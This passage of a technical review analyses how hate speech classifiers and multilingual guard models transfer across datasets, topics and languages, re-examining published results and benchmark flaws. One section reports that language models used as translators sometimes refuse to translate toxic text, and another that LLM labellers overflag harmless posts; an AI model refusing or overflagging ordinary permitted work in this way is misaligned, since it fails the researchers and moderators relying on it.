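Changing the dataset can lower a classifier's score more than changing the language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained multilingual BERT on OLID, an English dataset. The model scored 79.5 on OLID's own test posts, 43.1 on English posts from another dataset, MLMA, and 36.6 and 25.4 on MLMA's French and Arabic posts. The researchers therefore attribute 36.4 points of the loss to the dataset, and a further 6.5 (French) or 17.7 (Arabic) to the language.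 This split is rough, because it assumes that the dataset effect is the same in every language. The mix of classes also affects the scores. Only 12 percent of the English MLMA posts are harmless, and a classifier that called all of them offensive would score 47.

Ren and colleagues also merged the OLID training data with half of the MLMA posts in all three languages. The OLID score fell from 79.5 to 76.3, which is negative transfer, although the result comes from a single training run and 860 test posts. They attribute the drop to the curse of multilinguality. But the pool also contained English posts labelled under MLMA's rules, so the difference in labelling could also explain the drop, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

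Poor transfer from one dataset does not prove that pooling several will hurt performance. Shubeli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Antypas and Camacho-Collados in which pooling hate speech datasets raised average performance. But the average may hide losses, as in the fourteen-language study.

### Changing only the topic

Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, came close to isolating the effect of topic. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, with 20,000 in each language on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. Twenty students labelled the tweets as hateful, offensive or normal using the same guidelines, and five students labelled each tweet.

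The researchers trained BERT models on one topic and tested them on another. Their recovery ratio divides each model's score by the score of a model trained on the test topic itself. The figures below are the averages of the published ratios for each training topic over the four other topics.

| Training topic | Average recovery, English | Average recovery, Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99% | 93% |
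| Religion | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 96% | 95% |
| Politics | 95% | 90% |
| Sports | 94% | 88% |

Gender was the best source in English, and training on it worked slightly better for religion than training on religion did. In Turkish, race and religion were the best sources. Sports was the worst source in both languages, perhaps because of its slang. Gender was a good source but a difficult target. In both languages, models trained on the other topics reached on average only 91 percent of the score on gender that a model trained on gender did.

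These ratios use weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. Only 7 percent of the English tweets are hateful, so a model could lose a lot of accuracy on hateful tweets and still recover 96 percent overall. The Turkish ratios are more informative because 28 percent of those tweets are hateful.

Toraman and colleagues tested single sources, but a rough comparison from their tables suggests that adding four other topics to the training data made almost no difference on average. BERT trained on 90,000 English tweets from all five topics had a weighted F1 of 81.6. The five models that were each trained and tested on one topic, with 18,000 tweets per topic, averaged 81.7. In Turkish, the pooled model scored 77.7 and the single-topic models averaged 77.4.

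Mixing topics therefore seems to do little harm when the same people label everything by the same rules. One result suggests that using labels from other researchers is riskier. HateXplain is a BERT model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on about 20,000 posts, using the same three class names. After further fine-tuning on the new English tweets, it scored 79.6. Ordinary BERT fine-tuned only on those tweets scored two points higher.

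### One post under two labelling rules

Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2023), in *Label modification and bootstrapping for zero-shot cross-lingual hate speech detection*, collected similar posts with contradictory labels. In a dataset published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017, annotators marked a tweet calling another user "a little bitch" as hate. In a dataset of posts from Stormfront, a white-nationalist forum, annotators marked a slur aimed at one forum member as not hateful. They counted only attacks on groups as hate, a rule under which the tweet would not be hateful either.

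Suppose a developer wants a classifier that follows the Stormfront rule. The target data contain 100 personal insults of this kind, all marked harmless, and the source data contain 300, all marked hateful. If the classifier cannot tell which dataset an insult came from, it has to give all 400 the same score $p$. The usual training loss on them is

$$-300\log p - 100\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 300/400 = 0.75$. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every personal insult, and under the target's rule every one of these decisions is wrong. Trained on the target data alone, it would have learned a score near zero. Doubling the source data makes things worse, raising the score to 0.86.

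The two datasets usually differ in length, style and subject, and a flexible model can use these differences to learn when each labelling rule applies. It will then be right on typical target posts but may apply the source's rule to target posts that resemble the source. Raising the threshold can help if the source's annotators were merely stricter about the same kind of content, but not if the two rules rank posts differently, for example if insults to individuals rank as worse than polite contempt for a group under one rule and as less bad under the other.

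Such conflicts are hard to spot from the class names. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) broke down 20 definitions from platforms, official bodies, researchers and chatbots into 14 building blocks. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of datasets, warns that two datasets with identical label structures can be based on different ideas of hate.

Even a single dataset can yield conflicting labels if researchers convert its categories differently. The Davidson dataset has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. Gröndahl and colleagues used a version that counts offensive tweets as non-hateful, which leaves about 6 percent of the tweets labelled hateful. Shubeli and colleagues counted an offensive tweet as hateful if at least one annotator had called it hate, and dropped the other offensive tweets. In their test set, 53 percent of the tweets are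 labelled hateful.

### Modifying the labels

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tried to remove the conflict before training. Their source was the Stormfront dataset, with about 10,000 English examples, and their target was GermEval, a set of German tweets with four classes: abuse, insult, profanity and other. GermEval defines abuse as an attack on someone as a representative of a group, which is close to Stormfront's definition of hate, so they relabelled abuse as hate and the other three classes as non-hate. Stormfront also had 168 sentences that were hateful only in context, which they counted as hate, and 92 unusable ones, which they counted as non-hate.

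They then trained three models on English and tested them on German. A recurrent network reached a macro-F1 of 48.3, a convolutional network 40.1 and multilingual BERT 50.5. A classifier that never flags anything scores 43.9 on the relabelled test set. Training on German tweets raised the recurrent network's score to 58.9 and the convolutional network's to 64.3.

The researchers did not train a model with unmodified labels, so it is unknown how much of this came from the relabelling. Their BERT results may not use the new labels, because the reported precision and recall are only possible if 34 percent of the test tweets are hateful. That is exactly the combined share of abuse, insult and profanity, whereas abuse alone makes up 22 percent. The researchers apparently tested BERT on GermEval's broader category of offensive language, so its score is not comparable with the others.

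Dang and colleagues merged classes more crudely, folding "offensive" into "hate" in three of their sixteen datasets, and they acknowledge that combining hate, offensiveness and abuse in one class is a simplification. There is some evidence that adapting a source dataset helps. Datasets of implicit hate, which contains no open abuse, often put explicit abuse in the negative class. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that adapted versions of general datasets transferred to this task substantially better than the originals. But the comparison relied mainly on recall, which doesn't measure false alarms.

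An alternative is to keep the labelling schemes separate within one model. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) instruction-tuned a language model on a combination of many differing hate speech datasets, and the model often matched or beat the best encoder systems. In principle, an instruction can specify which labelling rule applies, so the model can label a personal insult differently under different schemes.

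### Fifty servers that share models

The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, and Mastodon is its largest microblogging service. Each server has its own administrator, usually a volunteer, who sets the rules and has little time to label posts. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these servers can help one another moderate without sharing their labelled posts.

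The dataset contains 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon servers in 17 languages, with 75 percent of posts in English and 18 percent in German. One task was to detect harmful content. The labels for this task came from Google's Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, because the server administrators' decisions were not available. A post counted as harmful if Perspective scored it above 0.5 on any of six attributes, such as toxicity or threat. The other two tasks were to detect posts by bots and to predict which posts their authors had put behind a content warning.

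For the local baseline, each server fine-tuned multilingual BERT on 128 of its own labelled posts, in eight steps of 16. In the collaborative system, FedMod, each server also fetched the model parameters of two other servers after every step and averaged them with its own. This is a form of federated learning, in which participants share model parameters and keep their data private. The sources here are therefore other servers' models, and averaging parameters replaces merging the training data.

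The researchers compared two ways of choosing these peers. The first chose them at random, with scores averaged over ten repetitions. The second chose the two servers whose trending hashtags were most similar, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of hashtags two servers share divided by the number that appear on either. The average macro-F1 scores were as follows.

| Task | Local model | Random peers | Similar peers |
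|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| Bot posts | 69 | 70 | 73 |
| Content warnings | 53 | 55 | 58 |

Similar peers beat random ones on every task, by two or three points. For harmful content, however, choosing peers at random still achieved six of the eight points gained. With only 128 posts each, the servers mostly needed more data, and almost any peer could provide it. Increasing the number of similar peers from two to ten helped most when labels were scarcest, improving the harmful-content score by 20 percent when each server had labelled 16 posts but by only 4 percent when each had labelled 128.

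Random peers were a fairly safe choice partly because of the experiment's design. Perspective had labelled every server's posts by the same rule, so the servers could differ in topic and language but not in their idea of harm. The researchers therefore ran further tests with altered labels:

- **Random mistakes.** They flipped a quarter of each server's training labels. The local score fell from 63 to 55, but sharing with similar peers brought it back to 63. Independent errors largely cancel out in the average.
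- **A more tolerant rule.** Half of the servers counted a post as harmful only if its Perspective score exceeded 0.8. The score of the other half fell by less than 3 percent, which was not statistically significant, although 68 percent of them had at least one tolerant peer.
- **Opposite rules.** Some servers reversed their labels completely. With a quarter of the servers reversed, the others lost 8 percent but still did better than with local models. With half of them reversed, sharing was worse than working alone.

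Choosing peers by hashtag similarity does not screen out servers with opposite rules. Two servers that discuss the same subjects but disagree about what is harmful look like ideal peers, and the average gives a peer's parameters the same weight whether they help or not. If half of the servers are opposed and peers are chosen without regard to this, a server with two peers has a three in four chance of getting at least one that is opposed. Bin Zia and colleagues call complete reversal unrealistic, but they note that malicious servers could do it on purpose and suggest reputation systems as a possible defence. A server could also test each peer's model on a few of its own labelled posts, which the experiment did not include.

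### Language models as labellers

Google is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, and researchers increasingly use language models to label text instead. This makes source datasets cheap to create in almost any language, but the labels may follow a different rule from those assigned by people.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. For 7.6 percent of the comments, at least half of the raters called them toxic. Asked the same question, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller open model, flagged 57 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled only a 5 percent sample and flagged 27 percent of it.

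A stricter threshold would lower these rates, but the models also make systematic errors because they treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent. Haiku called a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Even when Yue and Vance made seven language models flag only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

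A classifier trained on such labels would probably learn to overflag posts that address someone directly. Unlike the random mistakes on Mastodon, this error does not cancel out when developers add more machine-labelled data, because all seven models share it. The bias depends on the setting. Haiku also overflagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in conversations with chatbots.

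Shubeli and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B label posts from the target dataset, then fine-tuned BERT on the posts that LLaMA labelled with at least 85 percent confidence. Average AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.861 without any human labels from the target. But 7 percent of the confident labels were wrong in the Davidson dataset, 24 percent in HatEval and 35 percent in HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99 percent of the errors were harmless posts marked as hateful.

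The benefit shrank as more human labels became available. With 200 human-labelled target posts, adding the machine labels raised average AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. With 2,000, it raised AUC only from 0.891 to 0.899. OLMo-1B, a much weaker labeller, got 41 percent of its confident labels wrong. Adding its labels still raised AUC by 0.032 with 200 human labels, but lowered it by 0.003 with 2,000. On another dataset, ToxiGen, even the best combination of OLMo-1B's labels and human labels did worse than human labels alone. The text in these experiments came from the target dataset, so any harm must have come from the labels.

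Machine labellers can also miss too much hate speech. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had their three English-trained models vote on the labels for unlabelled German tweets, and the vote missed 573 of the 607 hateful ones. Fine-tuning on these labels raised the recurrent network's macro-F1 by only half a point and caused the convolutional network to stop flagging anything.

### Guard models for finance, medicine and law

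*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for specialised domains, where technical terms can disguise harmful requests. One example in the paper is a request for ways to obscure "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and hiding it could mislead investors.

The researchers extracted 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three language models from different companies then assigned each example to one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two of the three chose the same category. The training data combine 19,907 examples from finance, medicine and law with 36,746 general ones, which come from real chatbot conversations and existing safety datasets.

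On the specialised test set, ExpGuard's F1 for harmful prompts was 93.3, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, the best earlier guard model. ExpGuard also had the highest average on six public prompt benchmarks, with 85.7 against WildGuard's 84.2. The researchers then retrained ExpGuard several times, removing one part of the data at a time.

| Training data | Specialised prompts | Public prompt benchmarks |
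|---|---|---|
| All sources | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Without specialised data | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Without real conversations | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Without existing safety datasets | 93.4 | 81.3 |

Pooling did no visible harm here. Removing a source never raised a score by more than 0.1, and each source helped mainly on prompts that resembled it. One likely reason is that the researchers applied a single set of categories to all the data, which avoids the conflict over personal insults described above.

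Using the same labellers throughout also has a drawback. The three language models supplied the initial labels for the test set too, so a high score partly means that ExpGuard's answers match theirs. Some of the researchers, who had worked in banking, checked the financial examples and agreed with nearly all the labels, but they started from the models' answers. No experts checked the medical and legal examples. The labels can also be strict. For example, a question about arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds, is labelled harmful even though the practice isn't always illegal, according to the accompanying explanation. If all three models tend to overflag, ExpGuard could learn to do the same from the training data, and the medical and legal tests would count this as correct.

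## Few target-language labels, and retrieving similar examples from a large pool

A developer with a large pool of foreign data can usually label at least a few posts in the target language. Even a few dozen labels help a great deal, and the developer can also use the labeled posts to search the pool for the most similar examples.

### Training with no target labels

In zero-shot transfer, developers train a classifier only on other languages, then apply it unchanged to the target language. Nozza (2021) tested this in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, using multilingual BERT on English, Italian and Spanish tweets and treating hatred of immigrants and hatred of women separately. The datasets had consistent definitions and labelling schemes, so conflicting labelling rules should matter less than usual. These are the macro-F1 scores for hatred of women.

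| Training language | Tested on Italian | Tested on English | Tested on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 80.8 | 54.5 | 46.3 |
| English | 44.9 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| Spanish | 33.7 | 55.8 | 83.9 |

Italian and Spanish are closely related, yet each was a poor source for the other. Nozza traced much of the failure to a few swear words. *Porca puttana* joins the Italian words for "pig" and "slut", but Italians use it as a general exclamation, for example in a tweet about a broken washing machine. Annotators had marked all 276 test tweets containing it as harmless, but the zero-shot model misclassified every one. English has no equivalent expression used this way, so the model could rely only on the literal meaning of the words. Across all the Italian test tweets with such expressions, the zero-shot model classified 3 percent correctly, compared with 99 percent for a model trained on Italian.

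These expressions appear in 29 percent of the Italian test set, partly because the collectors searched for keywords, so the damage would be smaller on ordinary posts. The expressions also explain only part of the damage. Removing them from the data raised English-to-Italian transfer from 45 to 66, but Italian-to-Spanish transfer only from 46 to 48.

Adding a few target-language labels to training data from other languages can raise a classifier's score substantially. Nozza added one percent of the Italian training set, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data, and the Italian score rose from 44 to 66. Adding about 29 Spanish tweets raised the Spanish score from 60 to 70.

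Zero-shot transfer can fail badly for hatred of immigrants too. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, merged and re-split the original datasets and gave every language 1,618 training tweets. On Spanish, a classifier trained on Spanish then scored 80.9, and one trained on English scored 48.5. Transfer had seemed to work well on the original datasets, where the scores were 63.0 and 63.3, but those datasets differed in size, and the English test tweets differed from the training tweets.

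Encoders trained on more suitable text narrow the gap between transfer and training on the target language. Montariol and colleagues also tested XLM-T, a version of XLM-R trained further on about 200 million unlabelled tweets. In detecting hatred of women, it scored 60.6 when transferred from English to Italian, compared with 43.4 for multilingual BERT, though training on Italian still gave 90.3. Dang and colleagues continued pretraining BERT models on unlabelled web text before fine-tuning, which raised macro-F1 by about 3 percent on average over sixteen benchmarks, and by more where labels were scarce.

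### What each additional label is worth

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues measured how performance grows with the number of target-language labels. They trained classifiers on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian, with ten random samples of each size. Before this, they trained some of the XLM-T models on 20,000 English posts from one of three datasets. The target-language posts come last and can overwrite some of what the model learned from English, so this is not quite pooling.

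The table shows their published scores averaged over the five languages. The last column also averages over the three English datasets. The single-language models are encoders pretrained mainly for the target language.

| Target labels | Single-language model | XLM-T | XLM-T, English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 43 | 60 |
| 50 | 53 | 49 | 62 |
| 100 | 59 | 54 | 65 |
| 200 | 67 | 65 | 67 |
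| 500 | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| 2,000 | 74 | 72 | 72 |

With 10 target labels, the English data add 17 points. At 200 labels most of the benefit is gone, and by 500 there is none on average. In effect, the 20,000 English posts helped as much as 100 to 200 target posts would have. This resembles the earlier example of estimating a mean, where a biased source, however large, could replace only a limited number of target measurements. At 2,000 labels the single-language models are slightly ahead of both versions of XLM-T. This gives developers a reason to switch, but it isn't negative transfer as defined earlier, because the models are different.

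Röttger and colleagues summarise the curves with a formula in which the score $F$ depends on the logarithm of the number of labels $n$:

$$F = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln n.$$

By the formula, each doubling of $n$ should add 5.5 points for the single-language Spanish model and 2.5 points for XLM-T with one of the English datasets. But in the researchers' own scores, the Spanish model gained four points from 10 to 20 labels and one point from 1,000 to 2,000. Returns therefore diminish even faster than the formula implies, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that the two increases help equally.

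The sizes of the smallest training sets are a little misleading, because the researchers also used 500 labelled posts (300 for Arabic) to choose the best training epoch. A developer with 520 labelled Spanish posts would do better to train on most of them, since XLM-T without English data scored 48 with 20 Spanish labels and 77 with 500.

All the scores above come from test posts collected in the same way as the training posts. The researchers also used Multilingual HateCheck, a suite of about 3,000 test cases per language that cover different kinds of hate and difficult harmless text. The choice of English data mattered far more on this suite. One of the three English datasets contained posts that annotators had written to challenge classifiers. With 2,000 Spanish labels, XLM-T scored 80 on HateCheck if it had first trained on this dataset and 63 if it had not trained on any English dataset.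 In Italian, the scores were 75 and 51. The other two English datasets stopped helping much once there were around 500 target-language labels.

In Hindi and Arabic, more target labels made the HateCheck results worse. For models trained first on the same challenging English data, the Arabic score fell from 67 with 10 Arabic labels to 31 with 2,000, and the Hindi score fell from 62 to 33. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to narrow data collection, since the Hindi posts came from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics and the Arabic ones from keywords about conflict between Islamic sects. The share of hateful examples may also have contributed, since it is 12 percent in the Hindi data and 22 percent in the Arabic data but about 70 percent in HateCheck, judging by the score of a classifier that never flags anything. Similarly, *SEAHateCheck* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models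 on social media posts reduced false alarms but lowered performance on its test cases in Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

A few hundred posts from one narrow dataset can therefore represent the target language poorly. The researchers recommend labelling a small set and checking the benefit before labelling more, collecting posts in several ways, training on English first, and testing on more than one dataset.

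Target-language labels remain valuable for generative language models. Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, report an F1 of 56 on Roman Urdu without training and over 93 after fine-tuning a small fraction of a model's parameters. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt helps less. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), it raised Mistral-7B's F1 on Roman Urdu from 56 to 67. Mistral-7B is small by current standards, and stronger models may gain more from a few examples.

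### Retrieving the nearest neighbours

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, use the target posts to choose which part of the pool to train on. Their method has four steps:

1. **Embedding.** A multilingual sentence encoder, BGE-M3, turns every post in the pool and every labelled target post into a list of 1,024 numbers.
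2. **Retrieval.** For each target post, a search index finds the pool posts whose numbers are closest, measured by Euclidean distance. With 20 target posts and ten neighbours each, this gives up to 200 posts.
3. **Removing duplicates.** The program drops exact copies and keeps searching until it has the requested number.
4. **Training.** XLM-T trains on the target posts and the retrieved posts together, using the labels each post already had.

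An optional filter, maximum marginal relevance, also removes near-duplicates. It starts with at least twice as many candidates as needed and selects them one at a time. If $q$ is the target post and $S$ the set selected so far, the next choice is the candidate $v$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\cos(v,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\cos(v,s),$$

where the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. The first term rewards closeness to the target post, and the second penalises closeness to anything already selected. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight.

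The pool holds 265,671 posts from fourteen datasets. English makes up 67 percent of it and Turkish 17 percent. For each target, the researchers excluded all pool data in the same language and any English datasets with the same origin as the target data. They tested German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Turkish, using 10 to 2,000 target labels and five random seeds per setting.

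### Gains in eight languages

The table compares macro-F1 from the target posts alone with macro-F1 after adding 2,000 retrieved posts.

| Language | 20 target labels | 200 target labels | 2,000 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 48.1 → 68.6 | 66.9 → 70.2 | 72.7 → 71.7 |
| Turkish | 55.4 → 70.1 | 81.6 → 83.0 | 88.5 → 87.4 |
| German | 45.0 → 59.1 | 65.8 → 66.2 | 73.8 → 77.8 |
| Italian | 54.3 → 67.1 | 72.8 → 72.4 | 76.4 → 77.6 |
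| Spanish | 49.9 → 62.5 | 72.4 → 71.2 | 81.1 → 80.7 |
| Arabic | 51.7 → 61.7 | 68.0 → 67.4 | 66.9 → 70.2 |
| Hindi | 46.9 → 53.7 | 52.2 → 56.8 | 57.1 → 60.5 |
| French | 47.3 → 53.9 | 51.9 → 55.8 | 51.8 → 53.3 |
| Average gain | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With 20 labels, every language gains at least six points, but the baseline is very weak at this size. Its Hindi score of 46.9 is what a classifier gets by never flagging anything. With 200 labels or more, the average gain is just over one point. Some languages lose about a point, which is within the sampling error of a 2,000-post test set, but German still gains four points at 2,000 labels.

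Ghorbanpour and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the whole pool, so the retrieval step's advantage over blind pooling is unknown. In their closest test, they retrieved up to 100,000 posts for four of the languages. Average scores rose until about 2,000 posts and then gradually declined, which suggests that training on the whole pool would have done worse.

They also did not try adding 2,000 posts drawn at random from the pool. Any labelled hate speech may help a classifier that has seen only 20 posts, just as random peers provided most of the benefit in the Mastodon experiment. Consistent with this, training first on 20,000 English posts, without retrieval, averages 66.5 over all languages and target sizes, close to the 66.6 from adding 2,000 retrieved posts. The comparison somewhat favours English-first training, because the researchers reported the best of three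 English datasets each time. Retrieval still needs only a tenth as much source data, and the developer does not have to choose a dataset.

The mix of posts that the search returned also suggests that the method did little to favor some datasets over others. About 40 percent of the posts were hateful, compared with 37 percent of the pool. English posts were the most common, and the other languages appeared roughly in proportion to their share of the pool, except that German posts were rarer than expected and Spanish ones more common. Restricting the search to English changed the scores only slightly. The method may well choose better posts within each dataset.

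The redundancy filter made little difference in most languages. It helped Turkish the most, raising the average score with 2,000 retrieved posts from 79.7 to 80.8. Giving the target posts more weight helped most when there were few retrieved posts. In a preliminary test, using three copies of each Spanish target post raised the average score from 61.0 to 67.1 with 20 retrieved posts, but by only 0.3 with 2,000.

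### When retrieval did harm

Adding retrieved posts sometimes lowered the score far below the target-only baseline. In Turkish, adding 20,000 retrieved posts to 2,000 target posts lowered the score from 88.5 to 77.5. With 400 target posts, it fell from 84.5 to 63.2. But with 300 or 500 target posts, adding 20,000 retrieved posts changed the score by no more than about two points.

Such isolated drops look more like failed training runs than damage from irrelevant data. A Turkish classifier that never flags anything scores about 36. If four of the five runs scored 88 and the fifth 36, the average would be 77.6, almost exactly the reported figure. Two failed runs would account for most of the drop at 400 target posts. Failed runs could also explain an Italian result, where adding 20 retrieved posts to 2,000 target posts lowered the score from 76.4 to 69.3. The researchers reported only averages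 over the runs, so this explanation remains a guess.

Drops of this kind are more common with 20,000 retrieved posts than with fewer, so they may explain part of the decline that the researchers attribute to retrieving too many posts. A developer can easily notice a classifier that flags nothing and retrain it, but a steady loss caused by bad source data is harder to spot.

### Similar posts with opposite labels

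Retrieval selects individual posts, whereas the methods in the earlier cases accept or reject a whole source, such as a language or a server. A dataset about American politics may be mostly useless for Hindi but still contain a few hundred attacks on Muslims that resemble the Hindi ones, and retrieval can select only those. This makes it well suited to cases where the source and target data differ in topic.

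It can't detect differences in labelling. The joint distribution of texts $x$ and labels $y$ factors as

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

Retrieval selects source posts that are likely under the target's $P(x)$. The search does not use labels, so it ignores $P(y\mid x)$, which describes how annotators label a given text. As with the personal insults in the previous section, conflicting labels do the most damage when the classifier cannot distinguish the source texts from the target texts. Retrieving the closest texts could therefore select the posts for which a label conflict would be most harmful.

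Ghorbanpour and colleagues give ten examples of target posts with a retrieved neighbour, and six of the pairs have opposite labels, including all five Spanish ones. One Spanish tweet, labelled hateful, tells someone to shut up and adds an insult. Its English neighbour, which the researchers call a "strong match", says almost the same thing but is labelled non-hateful. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often labels conflict across the pool. The researchers had reviewed the fourteen definitions of hate speech and found them consistent, but this did not ensure that similar posts received the same label.

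Taboo expressions could cause the same problem. If the encoder places the Italian complaint about the washing machine near English insults to women, retrieval will add those insults to the training data with the label "hateful". With 20 target posts and 2,000 retrieved ones, each target post has about 100 neighbours, whose labels could easily outweigh its own. A developer could check whether the neighbours' labels agree with the target post's label, but the experiment did not do this. Such a check would be a simple form of the sample-level selection discussed later.

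### Translating the text and classifying it in English

Another way to use English data is to translate each post into English and run an English classifier on it, which requires no target-language labels. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared the AUC of this approach with that of direct classification in 17 languages, using several translation systems and eight publicly available classifiers.

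In 16 of the languages, the researchers could compare translation with classifiers whose training data did not match the test data. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier in 13 of them. Four of these wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean little because both approaches had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew, where translation did not win. Five of these six languages share one dataset, which suggests a problem with its labels or with how the researchers processed them. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages, losing only in Arabic. Some of the margins were large, with AUCs of 0.85 against 0.64 in Ukrainian and 0.96 against 0.75 in Turkish.

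Translation did less well against classifiers trained on matching data. It beat them in three of seven languages, matched them to two decimal places in two, and did worse in Spanish and Russian. Its largest gain was in Amharic, with an AUC of 0.99 against 0.88. This is surprising because the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and Amharic has the least web text of the 17 languages. *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) found that language models were significantly weaker at detecting hate speech in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrigna than in English.

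With the two classifiers held fixed, translation helped more in languages with more web text and when the translations were better. It is therefore most attractive when a good translator is available but a classifier trained on similar local data is not. A good translator may also handle taboo expressions by rendering *porca puttana* as a mild English exclamation, whereas a literal translation would repeat the zero-shot model's mistake.

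Language models used as translators sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. After Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation data, it refused less often in every language. AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but fell in some low-resource ones. In six of the seven lowest-resource languages, asking the original Llama model to judge toxicity directly was less accurate than translating the text and using an English classifier.

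Translation also does not change the English classifier's labelling rule. The French, Italian, Spanish and Turkish test sets come from Jigsaw, a series of toxic-comment competitions, as do the training data of the English classifier that worked best on them, so the labelling rules were probably similar. If the target labels followed a different definition of toxicity, they would still conflict with the classifier's rule, even if the translation were perfect.

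## Guard models trained on many languages at once

Developers of multilingual guard models mostly avoid the conflicts between labelling rules that come from merging different research groups' datasets. They machine-translate one English safety dataset into other languages, keep the English labels and train a single model on all the copies. Because every language has the same prompts and labels, pooling should do less harm than it did to Persian or Malay. It could still worsen performance in an individual language, but developers have rarely checked.

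### Thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a guard model on 13 languages and applied it to 100. They chose the 13 by looking at how XLM-R represents each language:

1. They translated MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, into all 100 languages that XLM-R covers.
2. XLM-R turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and they averaged these lists over all the sentences in a language. This gave one point per language.
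3. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorted the 100 points into eight groups of near neighbours.
4. From each group they picked between one and three languages with relatively plentiful data.

The languages chosen were English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The number of groups is hard to justify. Bansal and Mishra say that inertia, the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups, was highest at eight groups, but inertia is highest with a single group and falls as groups are added.

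The groups reflect how similarly the encoder represents two languages, whereas the clusters read from the hate speech transfer matrix reflected how well labels transferred. The two can differ. Indonesian was a good source of hate speech labels for Malay, but Malay was grouped with Chinese, Korean and Thai, and Indonesian with Filipino, Javanese and Esperanto.

To make their training data, Bansal and Mishra translated Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia dataset with about 30,000 human-labelled training examples, into the other 12 languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R in two sizes. The figures here are for the larger model, with 560 million parameters.

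On six benchmarks of prompts, also translated by machine, CREST averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 over eleven low-resource languages that it had not been trained on. As is usual for guard models, this is F1 for the harmful class alone rather than macro-F1. The lowest score among the eleven languages was 82.6, for Icelandic. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that speakers of Hausa or Pashto get nearly the same protection as speakers of English without anyone labelling or translating training data for them.

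### Benchmarks that cannot count false alarms

Four of the six benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. A classifier cannot raise a false alarm on them, so its F1 depends only on its recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}.$$

A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100 on all four benchmarks. If half the prompts in the other two are harmful, it would score 67 on each and average 89 across all six, which is higher than CREST's average.

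On the four benchmarks without harmless prompts, CREST averaged 88.7 in English and 88.4 in the eleven unseen languages. On the two with harmless prompts, it averaged 81.7 in English and 77.5 in the unseen languages. The real gap is therefore about four points, rather than the one and a half points obtained by averaging all six benchmarks.

The paper's one experiment on combining languages has the same weakness. Bansal and Mishra trained one classifier on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, and tested each on six languages from the Indic group and six from the East and Southeast Asian group. The table averages their published scores for each of the two kinds of benchmark.

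| Tested on | Trained on | Benchmarks with harmless prompts | Benchmarks without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | Hindi | 76.8 | 91.0 |
| Indic | Chinese | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Indic | Hindi and Chinese | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Chinese | 79.2 | 89.2 |
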